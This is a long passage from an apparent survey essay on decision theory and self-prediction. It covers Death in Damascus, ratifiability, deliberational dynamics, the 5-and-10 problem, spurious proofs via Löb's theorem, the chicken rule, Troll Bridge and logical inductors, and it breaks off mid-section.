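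Ismael's answer to the paradox has two parts. The first is that determinism doesn't give anything inside the world the knowledge that Laplace's intelligence would need. However many past events a forecaster has recorded, they fix the next one only if nothing else interferes, and no record of particular events can include the fact that it is complete. In relativity, some influences on a future event also come from places too far away for any signal to have reached the forecaster yet. The second part is that the forecaster can't calculate the flash without taking its own forecast into account, so it would have to predict what it was going to predict. The second part explains more, because a silent onlooker can predict the box without surveying the universe, so ignorance of distant events can't be the reason an announced forecast fails. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*,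 thinks that the paradox has no bearing on determinism and shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

Forecasts can also make themselves true. If someone asks a computer what answer is about to appear on its screen, whatever it displays is correct. Ismael regards a decision as this kind of forecast. On this view, an agent can't be wrong about what it is deciding, because its answer determines what it decides. It is therefore free to give the answer whose effects it likes best. Joyce similarly holds that a decision is a belief that makes itself true.

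### Contrary agents and their own forecasts

If Bob predicts his own choices and always does the opposite of his final prediction, that prediction is always wrong. Askell allows that such a Bob may be impossible. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between making up his mind and acting, he never gets the chance to defy it. That argument is much weaker when someone else makes the predictions.

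Askell argues that deliberation limits prediction. If an agent is free to choose, its choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it never chooses at random. This claim is weaker than Levi's thesis because it rules out only some accurate predictions, but it also applies to predictions by other people. Askell doubts that it should worry anyone much, since the hard cases are those in which the prediction affects the act.

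Such choices raise a difficulty for Joyce, who says that an agent's credence that they will perform an act is never a reason for or against it. If Bob enjoys doing what he thought he wouldn't do, his credence that he will stay at home makes going out more attractive. This added pleasure seems to be as good a reason to go out as any other pleasure.

### Death in Damascus

An agent with no wish to defy predictions can be in much the same position. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) retells the best-known example, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death goes to the city named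 in his appointment book, which was written weeks earlier from reliable predictions. The man knows this, and he dies if and only if he is in the city that the book names.

Suppose that the predictions are perfect, that survival is worth 10 and that the journey to Aleppo costs 1. The possible outcomes are:

| | The book names Damascus | The book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
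| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let q be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Because he trusts the predictions completely, q is also his credence that the book names Aleppo. If he follows causal decision theory, he treats the book as a fact that his choice can't affect, and the values are:

Staying: 10q

Going: 10(1 − q) − 1

If he is certain that he will stay, q is 0, so staying is worth 0 and going is worth 9. If he is certain that he will go, staying is worth 10 and going is worth −1. In both cases, he would rather be in the city he expects not to be in. The two options are equal when 10q = 9 − 10q, so q = 0.45 and each is worth 4.5.

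A follower of evidential decision theory does not have this problem. Conditional on either choice, he is sure to die, so he stays and saves the cost of the journey. A causal agent's problem also depends on how accurate the predictor is. If predictions come true with probability 0.6 whichever city he chooses, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), where q is his credence that he will go there, and the two options have equal expected value at q = 0.25. If the predictor is right between 50 and 55 per cent of the time, staying is at least as good as going for every value of q, so he can stay.

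Unlike in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent here needs a credence about which city is in the book to rank its options. By Spohn's formula, an agent with this credence also has a credence that it will go to Aleppo. If the predictor is perfect, its credence that Aleppo is in the book equals its credence that it will go there. An agent that refuses to have credences about its own acts therefore can't rank the two cities.

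### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for choices of this kind in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*. An option A is ratifiable if no other option has a higher expected utility when every option is evaluated using the beliefs the agent would have if it were confident of choosing A.

Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes the ratifiability test. An agent confident that it will take both expects the opaque box to be empty, so it prefers taking both and getting $1,000 to taking only the opaque box and getting nothing. Taking one box fails, because an agent confident that it will do so expects the million to be there and would gain another $1,000 by taking both. In the Damascus case, neither staying nor going passes. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept, because an agent that expects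 to make a ratifiable choice has no reason to switch. The test also applies to whole policies, and some learning algorithms can settle only on policies that pass it.

Randomising can restore a ratifiable option. Armendt cites Harper's result that, if the journey is free, letting a fair coin decide whether to go to Aleppo is ratifiable. This assumes that Death can predict that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. Allowing the toss also adds an option to the original problem, and Armendt warns against claiming to have solved a problem by changing it. In some versions, Death punishes anyone who tosses a coin.

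### How credences move to an equilibrium

Skyrms also developed a theory, called deliberational dynamics, of how the man's credences change while he thinks. The man evaluates both options with his present credences, notices which looks better, and becomes more confident that he will choose it. This also changes his credence about the book, so he has to evaluate the options again. The process stops when neither option looks better. Skyrms says that a rule for changing credences "seeks the good" if it raises the credence of an option only when that option is better than the status quo, and also raises the total credence of all the options that are better than the status quo. The status quo is the average value of all the options, weighted by the agent's current credences.

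Suppose the man begins with q = 0.2. Staying is worth 2 and going is worth 7, so the status quo is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. Going is better than that, so q rises. A simple rule is to change q by some fixed multiple of the difference between the two values, which is 5 at the start. With a multiple of 0.02, q rises by 0.1 to 0.3. Staying is now worth 3 and going 6, so the next rise is 0.06. Larger multiples produce different paths:

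| Multiple | Successive values of q |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.36, 0.396, 0.418, and on towards 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.36, 0.504, 0.418, and on towards 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, and so on for ever |

With the middle rule, the man wavers between the two cities but less each time, and with the last he never settles. Armendt explains that in this problem, credences that change continuously are sure to reach equilibrium, while those that change in separate steps may oscillate unless the steps shrink as deliberation goes on. In Newcomb's problem, the agent grows more and more confident that it will take both boxes, without oscillating.

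Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has to reach the equilibrium before it acts. Frank Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, and that the steps are only a way of seeing that such a state exists. Joyce argues that an agent should use all the free evidence that bears on what its acts will cause. Its own changing inclinations are such evidence, so it should keep thinking until they stop changing. The forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* objects that adding an intermediate step with no causal effects can change what Joyce's theory recommends. Armendt thinks it can be rational to stop before equilibrium, because thinking takes time and causal decision theory endorses, at every moment, whatever is best by the agent's current beliefs.

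Armendt uses this to answer a well-known objection by Andy Egan. Mary wants to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will go through with it, but most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. To add some figures, suppose her chance of hitting is 0.8 if she is the kind of person who refrains and 0.2 if she is the kind who shoots. If her credence that she will shoot is 0.1, her chance of hitting is 0.74 and shooting is worth 4.8. If that credence rises to 0.9, shooting is worth −4.8. Egan holds that shooting is plainly irrational and that causal decision theory endorses it. Armendt replies that the theory endorses it only while Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot, and that Egan's intuition comes from following her deliberation for only one step, when another step would make shooting attractive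 again.

### What to do at the equilibrium

At q = 0.45 the man knows that both cities are worth 4.5 to him, but he still has to be in one of them. When two options are equally good, any way of choosing between them is as good as any other, so his credence doesn't require him to go to Aleppo, or even to go with a probability of 0.45. Schwarz (2017) concludes in *Dicing with death* that something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Arntzenius proposes treating the man's credences as the probabilities of a mixed act, so that being 45 per cent confident of going amounts to going with that probability. Armendt advises him just to pick, which at least saves him from having to calculate the equilibrium, a difficult task in more complicated problems.

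Picking a city doesn't make the choice ratifiable, because once the man sees himself riding towards Aleppo, q rises towards 1 and he wishes he had stayed. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act, but Armendt and Joyce don't, since in this problem the man will regret choosing either city.

The figure of 4.5 is strange. The predictions are perfect, so the man is certain that he will die wherever he goes, yet he values each city at 4.5 because he evaluates both with the same divided opinion about what is written in the book. The essay *Death in Damascus* shows how this can lose him money. He may buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives, and must choose the ticket and the city together. If he doesn't revise his beliefs as he chooses, he buys the ticket, then realises that it is worthless and sells it back for a cent. He can't avoid this by reconsidering until he finds a choice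 that ratifies itself, because no such choice exists. Waiting for equilibrium doesn't help either. If the journey is free, he then gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, so he values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it.

Schwarz adds a case in which reaching the equilibrium is fatal. Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. If he settles firmly on either city, he has a 40 per cent chance of living, so it seems that he should settle on one, even though neither choice is ratifiable. One could insist on ratifiability and conclude that every choice open to him is irrational, but Schwarz is not sure that this is right.

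## The 5-and-10 problem: proofs about one's own action that make themselves true

The man in Damascus can't settle on a city. An agent can also settle too easily, like the agent with the two bills once it was certain of taking the $5. The 5-and-10 problem offers one explanation of why a competent reasoner would become certain of that. The agent proves, without error, that it will take the $5, and it takes the $5 because of the proof.

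### An agent that acts on proofs

The agents in this problem reason only by proof, without probabilities. No real agent is like this, but the setting is precisely defined. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev treats the world and the agent as two computer programs. The world program runs the agent and then returns a number that measures how well things went. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read the code of both. It doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, because a short program can reconstruct its own code. For the two bills, the world program returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and 10 if it takes the $10 bill.

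The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic contains sentences about what a program will return and which sentences have proofs. Work on the problem generally assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives an exact version of the agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai in which an agent chooses a whole policy by asking what would follow from its having that policy.) For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first payoff u for which there is a proof of "if I take this action, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether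 a given sentence has a proof, so that no search runs forever.

### The logician's "if" and Löb's theorem

The sentences the agent looks for are material conditionals, which means that "if p, then q" is true unless p is true and q is false. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is therefore true of any agent that takes the $5. It can also be provable, because once arithmetic proves that p is false, it proves "if p, then q" for every q.

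The other ingredient is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It holds for every sentence P:

If arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", then arithmetic proves P.

Since arithmetic is sound, the sentence "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P. But by Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove that sentence only when it can also prove P.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, because a proof of L can be checked within arithmetic. So it proves P. We began with a proof that if P is provable, then P, so P is true. We can carry out all this reasoning within arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and P follows.

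If P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P" means that arithmetic is consistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same limit makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that uses the same proof system.

### How the agent proves that the $10 is worth nothing

Suppose the agent tries a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill and a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen's derivation then runs as follows:

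1. Arithmetic proves "if I take the $5, the payoff is 5" from the world program alone, so the agent records 5 for the $5 bill.
2. Suppose that arithmetic proves "I take the $5".
3. Then it also proves "I don't take the $10", because the agent returns only one action.
4. Then it proves "if I take the $10, the payoff is 0", because it has refuted the "if" part.
5. The agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill, so it records 0.
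6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
7. So if "I take the $5" is provable, the agent takes the $5. Arithmetic can prove this by going through the agent's code.
8. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "I take the $5", this time without supposing anything.
9. The agent therefore does record 0 for the $10 bill, and it takes the $5.

The agent finds a proof of "If I take the $10, the payoff is 0," which is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If I take the $10, the payoff is 10" is also true and provable, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof. Checking more carefully for errors wouldn't help, since there are none.

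The derivation depends on the search order and on the agent's ability to reason about it. If the agent tried 0 first for the $5 bill and 10 first for the $10 bill, the same argument would prove that it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that for this class of agents, only the true payoff and the payoff the agent tries first matter for each action. If arithmetic proves a wrong payoff for an action, it has proved two incompatible payoffs, so it also proves that the agent won't take that action. It then proves every payoff for the action, including the one the agent tries first. The agent therefore always records either that payoff or the true one, and Benson-Tilsen can calculate which action it will take from these pairs of numbers.

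### Fallenstein's observation and Slepnev's construction

Slepnev's 2010 agent didn't have this fault. It collected all the proofs it could find, up to some maximum length, that if it took a certain action, it would get a certain payoff. It then took the action with the highest proven payoff. Most of these conditionals had false premises, but the one it acted on had a true premise because the agent took that action. If the agent had derived a contradiction from the assumption that it would take some other action, it could have proved an enormous payoff for that action and would have taken it.

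A reader of Slepnev's essay noticed that a small change could introduce the fault. Suppose that action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, and that the agent uses a module to estimate the probability that logical statements are true. The module assigns 99 per cent to both "if I take action 1, the payoff is 1" and "if I take action 2, the payoff is 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements are then true. Rating the module by how rarely it assigns a high probability to false statements would therefore not reveal the fault.

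Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that what became known as spurious proofs threaten agents of this type. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (posted as cousin_it, 2012) gives a concrete case in which a separate program supplies the agent's proofs. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks each proof it receives, and acts on it only if it validly proves that some action yields u and that not taking that action yields at most u. Otherwise the agent solves the problem in its own way. The supplier looks only for a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5".

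If that sentence has a proof, the supplier finds it and the agent takes action 1. The first half of the sentence is then true because the payoff is 5, and the second half is true because the agent took action 1. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5.

In the comments on the post, Vladimir Nesov attributed the problem to the supplier's selectiveness. The supplier accepts only the spurious argument and ignores the natural one, and the agent acts on whatever argument it is given. In this way, an adviser that never asserts anything false could persuade an agent to take any action.

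It is less clear how often an agent that does its own searching would be misled. One reader tried to build a world that would trap an agent that takes the shortest suitable proof, but Slepnev kept finding gaps in the reader's arguments. Slepnev also describes how the trap could arise by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A proof that goes through the calculation becomes long, but the spurious proof doesn't need to cover that branch and stays about as short as before. An agent that looks first at actions with short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the slow branch pays 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action.

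Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the fault to comparing actions. An agent that needs only a proof that some action will achieve its goal is safe, because it takes that action, so the premise is true. An agent that compares payoffs also relies on a conditional about an action it won't take. Fallenstein argues that the problem affects even agents much less ambitious than those that look for a provably best action, which a realistic agent can seldom find. Suppose an agent departs from its default action only if it can prove that another action pays more. If its default is to take the $10, it can prove that taking the $10 pays 1 and taking the $5 pays 5, switch to the $5, and so make the claim about the $10 true.

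Gary Drescher described the same basic pattern before the 5-and-10 problem, using a robot that never crosses the street. The statement "if I cross, a car hits me", read as a material conditional, is true of this robot even when the road is empty, because the robot never crosses. If the robot could prove that it would stay on the pavement, it could also prove this statement.

### Is the mistake in the word "if"?

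In ordinary English, "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" is about what taking the $10 would lead to, and it is plainly false. A material conditional isn't about what an action would lead to. So one could say that the agent reasoned correctly about one kind of "if" and then used the result as though it were about the other. Benson-Tilsen largely accepts this diagnosis and calls the conditional about the $10 an accident, because it is true for reasons unrelated to how the payoff depends on the action.

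A better interpretation of "if" is hard to find. Philosophers usually evaluate "if p were so, q would be so" by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours in which p is true. But if the agent is a deterministic program, the fact that it returns the $5 is a logical fact, like the fact that 7 is prime, so there is no possible world in which the same program returns the $10. The agent needs a way to work out what would follow from something impossible, and the standard accounts of "would" give little guidance on how to do that.

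One reader of Slepnev's post suggested hiding the agent's code from it and treating its output as a blank. The agent would then work out the payoff for each way of filling the blank. This is a form of intervening, and it gives the right answer for the two bills. But Wei Dai and Slepnev wanted an agent that could also handle Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor may be running a second copy of the agent's program. The agent is supposed to work out for itself that this copy will return the same output it does. If it fills in only its own blank, the copy's output stays fixed and taking both boxes looks better. If someone marks all the copies in advance, the agent takes one box, but that person has already done the hardest part, which is finding the copies.

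*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* attributes the problem to the agent's rule for acting. Imagine an agent that will do something disastrous if it can prove that it will, and will otherwise drink coffee. By Löb's theorem, it does the disastrous thing. The flaw in this rule is easy to see, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The essay argues that the agent with the two bills follows the same rule less obviously, because it takes the $5 if it can prove that it will.

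That account of the derivation is accurate, but nobody wrote the bad rule into the agent. The rule follows from an unlucky search order and two instructions that look sensible, to find a payoff for each action and to take the action with the highest payoff. A programmer could easily write both instructions without noticing the problem.

### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy makes the disguised rule false. Before the agent looks for payoffs, it searches, for each action, for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

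Suppose arithmetic proves "I take the $5". Then it also proves "I don't take the $10", so the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic has proved something false. Arithmetic is sound, so no such proof exists. Löb's theorem no longer applies, because the derivation needed the agent to take the $5 whenever it provably would, and now the agent does the opposite. The agent is like the box that flashes whichever light nobody predicted, except that the predictions it would defy are proofs of what it will do, and it never finds one.

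Slepnev published a full version in 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. After applying the chicken rule, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to fill the opaque box and once to see which boxes it takes. Arithmetic can prove from the world program alone that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000. If arithmetic also proved that taking one box pays 42, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if arithmetic is sound, only the intended payoffs are provable, and the agent takes one box.

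The agent can't make this argument itself, because the argument depends on arithmetic being sound. Slepnev values the result because it gives "optimal" a clear meaning in a deterministic world. The agent takes whichever action its proof system shows to be best, if there is one. An agent that searches only for proofs up to a maximum length depends on an arbitrary number unrelated to its situation. But if some action has no provable payoff, the first agent is stuck, and Slepnev says this often happens in games between players who aren't alike.

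Some proof-based agents avoid the 5-and-10 problem without the rule. *Troll Bridge*, an essay by Abram Demski, describes one derived from Slepnev's first agent. This agent considers every payoff it can prove for each action and takes the action with the highest. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields any payoff, including the highest on its list, so it would take the $10.

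Benson-Tilsen nevertheless proves that playing chicken is the only way to win. The theorem covers agents that know their own search order, and shows that only one kind of order guarantees the best action in every world. For each action, the agent must first try to prove a payoff at least as high as any that the world could provide. Such an agent still doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because searching from the top down has the same effect. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action would yield the first payoff it tries, which would give it a reason to take the action.

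Benson-Tilsen is unhappy with this rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also harder to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities, which have their own version of the 5-and-10 problem.

Another complaint is that spurious proofs can avoid the rule by relying on something that accompanies the action. Suppose the agent always pictures the amount it is about to take, and we can prove from a scan of its workings that it will picture a 5 and not a 10. We can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will have pictured a 10. Assuming it takes the $10 then implies that it both does and doesn't picture a 10, and from that contradiction we can prove any payoff without first proving what the agent will take.

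This reasoning doesn't get around the full chicken rule. A supposition that leads to a contradiction is false, so the reasoning already contains a proof that the agent won't take the $10. An agent with an oracle would learn that this proof exists and take the $10. The complaint may apply to an agent with limited time whose check for such proofs is less thorough than its search for payoffs. Its more general point is harder to answer. The rule prevents one kind of contradiction, but it doesn't explain what makes a claim about an untaken action correct.

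### Do short proofs mark the genuine consequences?

Proof length might supply that explanation. Proving that the $10 pays 10 only requires reading the world program, whereas the spurious proof relies on the agent's code and Löb's theorem. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling a conditional silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or to prove its "then" part on its own. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by altering the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. His world with the slow calculation is also a problem for the idea, because the spurious proof can be much shorter there.

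Scott Garrabrant proposed a more careful conjecture. Roughly, q is a genuine consequence of p if one can prove q from p much more briefly than one can prove the opposite of q from p. Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample. In it, action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. It can't, so it takes action 2. One can then prove in arithmetic that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. There is no proof of any length that it gets something else, so the 0 counts as a genuine consequence under the conjecture. But anyone who thinks arithmetic is consistent would expect action 1 to yield 10.

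The strange part is that arithmetic can prove the 0. A related example, also due to Eisenstat, makes it easier to see how.

### A troll under the bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a stupid reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic, arithmetic, is inconsistent. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying on this side, and −10 for crossing when arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and stays where it is if it can prove nothing useful. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the agent could get 10 by crossing.

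*Troll Bridge* shows that it will refuse. Call the sentence "if I cross, the payoff is −10" the warning. Reasoning in arithmetic, the agent can argue:

1. Suppose that the warning is provable.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. Given my code, I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. So arithmetic proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that I don't cross.
4. If it proves that I don't cross, it also proves "if I cross, the payoff is 10". But my code makes me cross whenever that sentence is provable, and arithmetic can check this. So arithmetic also proves that I do cross.
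5. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if the warning is provable, then if I cross, the payoff is −10. In other words, if the warning is provable, it is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, the warning is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying yields 0. Unless arithmetic is inconsistent, it can't prove that crossing yields more, so it stays. The warning is then true because the agent doesn't cross.

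Demski's essay initially makes the two suppositions in the opposite order, starting with the crossing. A commenter objected that this applies Löb's theorem inside a supposition, which isn't valid in general. The order above avoids this problem, and the essay uses it when extending the argument to an agent that learns from repeated crossings.

This agent chooses correctly between the two bills, although it reasons about them in a similar way. It takes the $10, and the only scenarios in which it takes the $5 are ones in which its logic has proved something false. So when it supposes that it takes the $5, it is supposing that its reasoning has failed. This is harmless because the $5 bill is worth $5 either way. The supposition matters with the troll, who makes the payoff depend on whether the agent's reasoning has failed. Soares and Fallenstein's agent made much the same mistake about the cosmic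 ray.

### Is it irrational to stay off the bridge?

Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross, not to the refusal itself. A proof-based agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it has no way of weighing a small risk. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure. It also treats its choice as if it could affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

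*Troll Bridge* compares this with a standard problem for evidential decision theory, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that conditions on its action may give up smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. The agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. Both agents reason backwards from an action to its causes. At the bridge, the inference runs from "I cross" to "I must have proved that crossing is the better choice". Intervening on the action would cut its link to those causes, but nobody has a satisfactory way to intervene on logical facts, which have no agreed causal order.

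Several readers defended the agent's reasoning, which one of them put this way: if I cross, I must have proved that it was a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski replied with a chess example. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. She should have judged the move before drawing conclusions about what sort of player would make it.

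The defender answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day may reasonably take a reckless-looking move as a sign that today is a bad day. Demski agreed but narrowed the objection. The inference is sound if the player has an independent reason to think the move reckless, but circular if the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly afterward, and she expects that only because the move looks bad. The dispute is then about which case fits the agent at the bridge. The agent has something like an independent reason, because it knows before it starts that it can't prove the bridge safe and that it acts only on proof. Demski was therefore inclined to think that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sound case.

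Another reader distinguished between the agent and an onlooker. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, so the agent's proof is a correct forecast for the onlooker. But while the agent is still deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and this seems the best account of what has gone wrong, although it brings back the problem of how to define what would happen if the agent crossed.

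With the original troll, the result also depends on what the agent does by default. If the agent crossed when it could prove nothing useful, crossing would no longer show that its logic was inconsistent, and the argument would fail. Demski answers that the troll can be changed to blow up the bridge in that case too. In the general form of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for what its own theory would count as a bad reason. This rescues the argument, but the troll now seems designed to defeat one particular agent. Demski admits that such trolls are not a practical worry. They test theories of what an agent should expect from actions it doesn't take, and a theory can fail that test however rare trolls are.

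The chicken rule, or a search order with the same effect, keeps the agent from rejecting the $10 because of a spurious proof. At the bridge, it leads to another spurious proof. *Troll Bridge* doesn't recommend dropping the rule, because ordinary spurious proofs would then return, and they are much more common than situations like the bridge. It leaves open whether a full theory of logical counterfactuals would solve both problems or whether the bridge is too hard a test. The case against the agent would be stronger if it could weigh risks and still refused to cross, even when it would lose almost nothing in the explosion. To weigh those risks, the agent would have to assign probabilities to the results of its own reasoning.

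## Being uncertain about the output of one's own algorithm

A deterministic agent that can read its own code has enough information to work out what it will do, but it may still not know, because working it out takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program might not know its output. They may not have seen the input, or they may not have finished the calculation, for example when the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. An observation can remove the first kind of uncertainty. The second kind, called logical uncertainty, is about facts that follow from what one already knows, and only more calculation can reduce it.

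Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, arithmetic proves this, so every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies that the digit is even. A reasoner that follows this rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It must be just as sure of its own program's output, which is why the agent could not assign a value to the $10 bill.

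### Probabilities as market prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors replace the rule with a weaker one, which they explain using a stock market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price each day is the sentence's probability that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes new theorems. The traders are programs that can run for longer each day, up to some fixed power of the number of days so far.

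If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was published, every further share would bring a profit of 50 cents, so the trader's winnings would grow without limit, even though it risked only what it spent before the proof. A trader exploits a market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible winnings are not, where the possibilities at each stage are all the assignments of truth values that the theorems published so far leave open. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which their combined orders can earn almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

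Any pattern that a trader could spot and profit from must eventually show up in the prices. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If someone can quickly write down a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will take far longer to find. These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, so its interest is theoretical. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some confidence about what the program will do before it has a proof. An agent can be in the same position with its own program.

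A market can price sentences about its own prices without contradicting itself. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents". A share in it is worth $1 if the price that day is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. This works because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell at another does neither at some price in between.

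The price is still wrong on any single day, like any probability announced to the defiant Bob, because the sentence is either true or false. But no efficient trader can profit from a pattern in these errors, so the price is as good as a probability can be for a reasoner with limited time.

### Algorithms that predict themselves

Scott Garrabrant has used logical inductors to build a series of small algorithms that consult predictions of their own output. Each one repeatedly chooses between left and right. The simplest goes left if the inductor gives "I go left" a probability below ½, and otherwise goes right. If it went left too often, this probability would rise and the algorithm would go right. The algorithm is deterministic, but in the long run it behaves like a fair coin. It may go left many times in a row, but its frequency of going left keeps returning arbitrarily close to ½. The same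 is true on any set of choices that is easy to pick out in advance. If we replace ½ with another number p, the algorithm behaves like a biased coin that lands on left with frequency p.

The next algorithm plays a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. It compares the probabilities of winning conditional on going left and on going right, and picks the direction with the higher one. It may still never go left, because the inductor may put the probability of winning near 0 for left and at ½ for right. The algorithm then always goes right, and its results confirm the estimate of ½. Since it never goes left, the wrong estimate for left is never tested.

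Garrabrant's fourth algorithm adds exploration. It uses a small number ε, such as 0.01. If the probability that it will go left is below ε, it goes left, and if the probability that it will go right is below ε, it goes right. Otherwise it picks the option with the better chance of winning. Traders who bet that left loses now lose money often enough for the price to become accurate, and the algorithm ends up going left about 99 per cent of the time.

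The last algorithm explores in the same way but asks a different question: given that I won, which way did I probably go? It then goes left with that probability, using the method of the biased coin. If it goes left with probability q, it wins by going left with probability q and by going right with probability (1 − q)/2, so:

P(left | won) = q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q)

The inductor's prediction of q already accounts for the copying, so q can settle only where copying leaves it unchanged, which is at 0 or 1. The algorithm doesn't drift towards left in steps, as it would if repeated copying moved q from ½ to ⅔, then ⅘, then 8/9. Exploration rules out 0, so the algorithm ends up behaving like the previous one, without ever comparing its options directly.

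### The two bills with probabilities

The algorithm that never goes left has the same problem as the agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a version of this 5-and-10 problem in which the agent's utility is the amount it takes divided by ten, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent takes the $5 if the inductor's expected utility is higher given that it takes the $5 than given that it takes the $10. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

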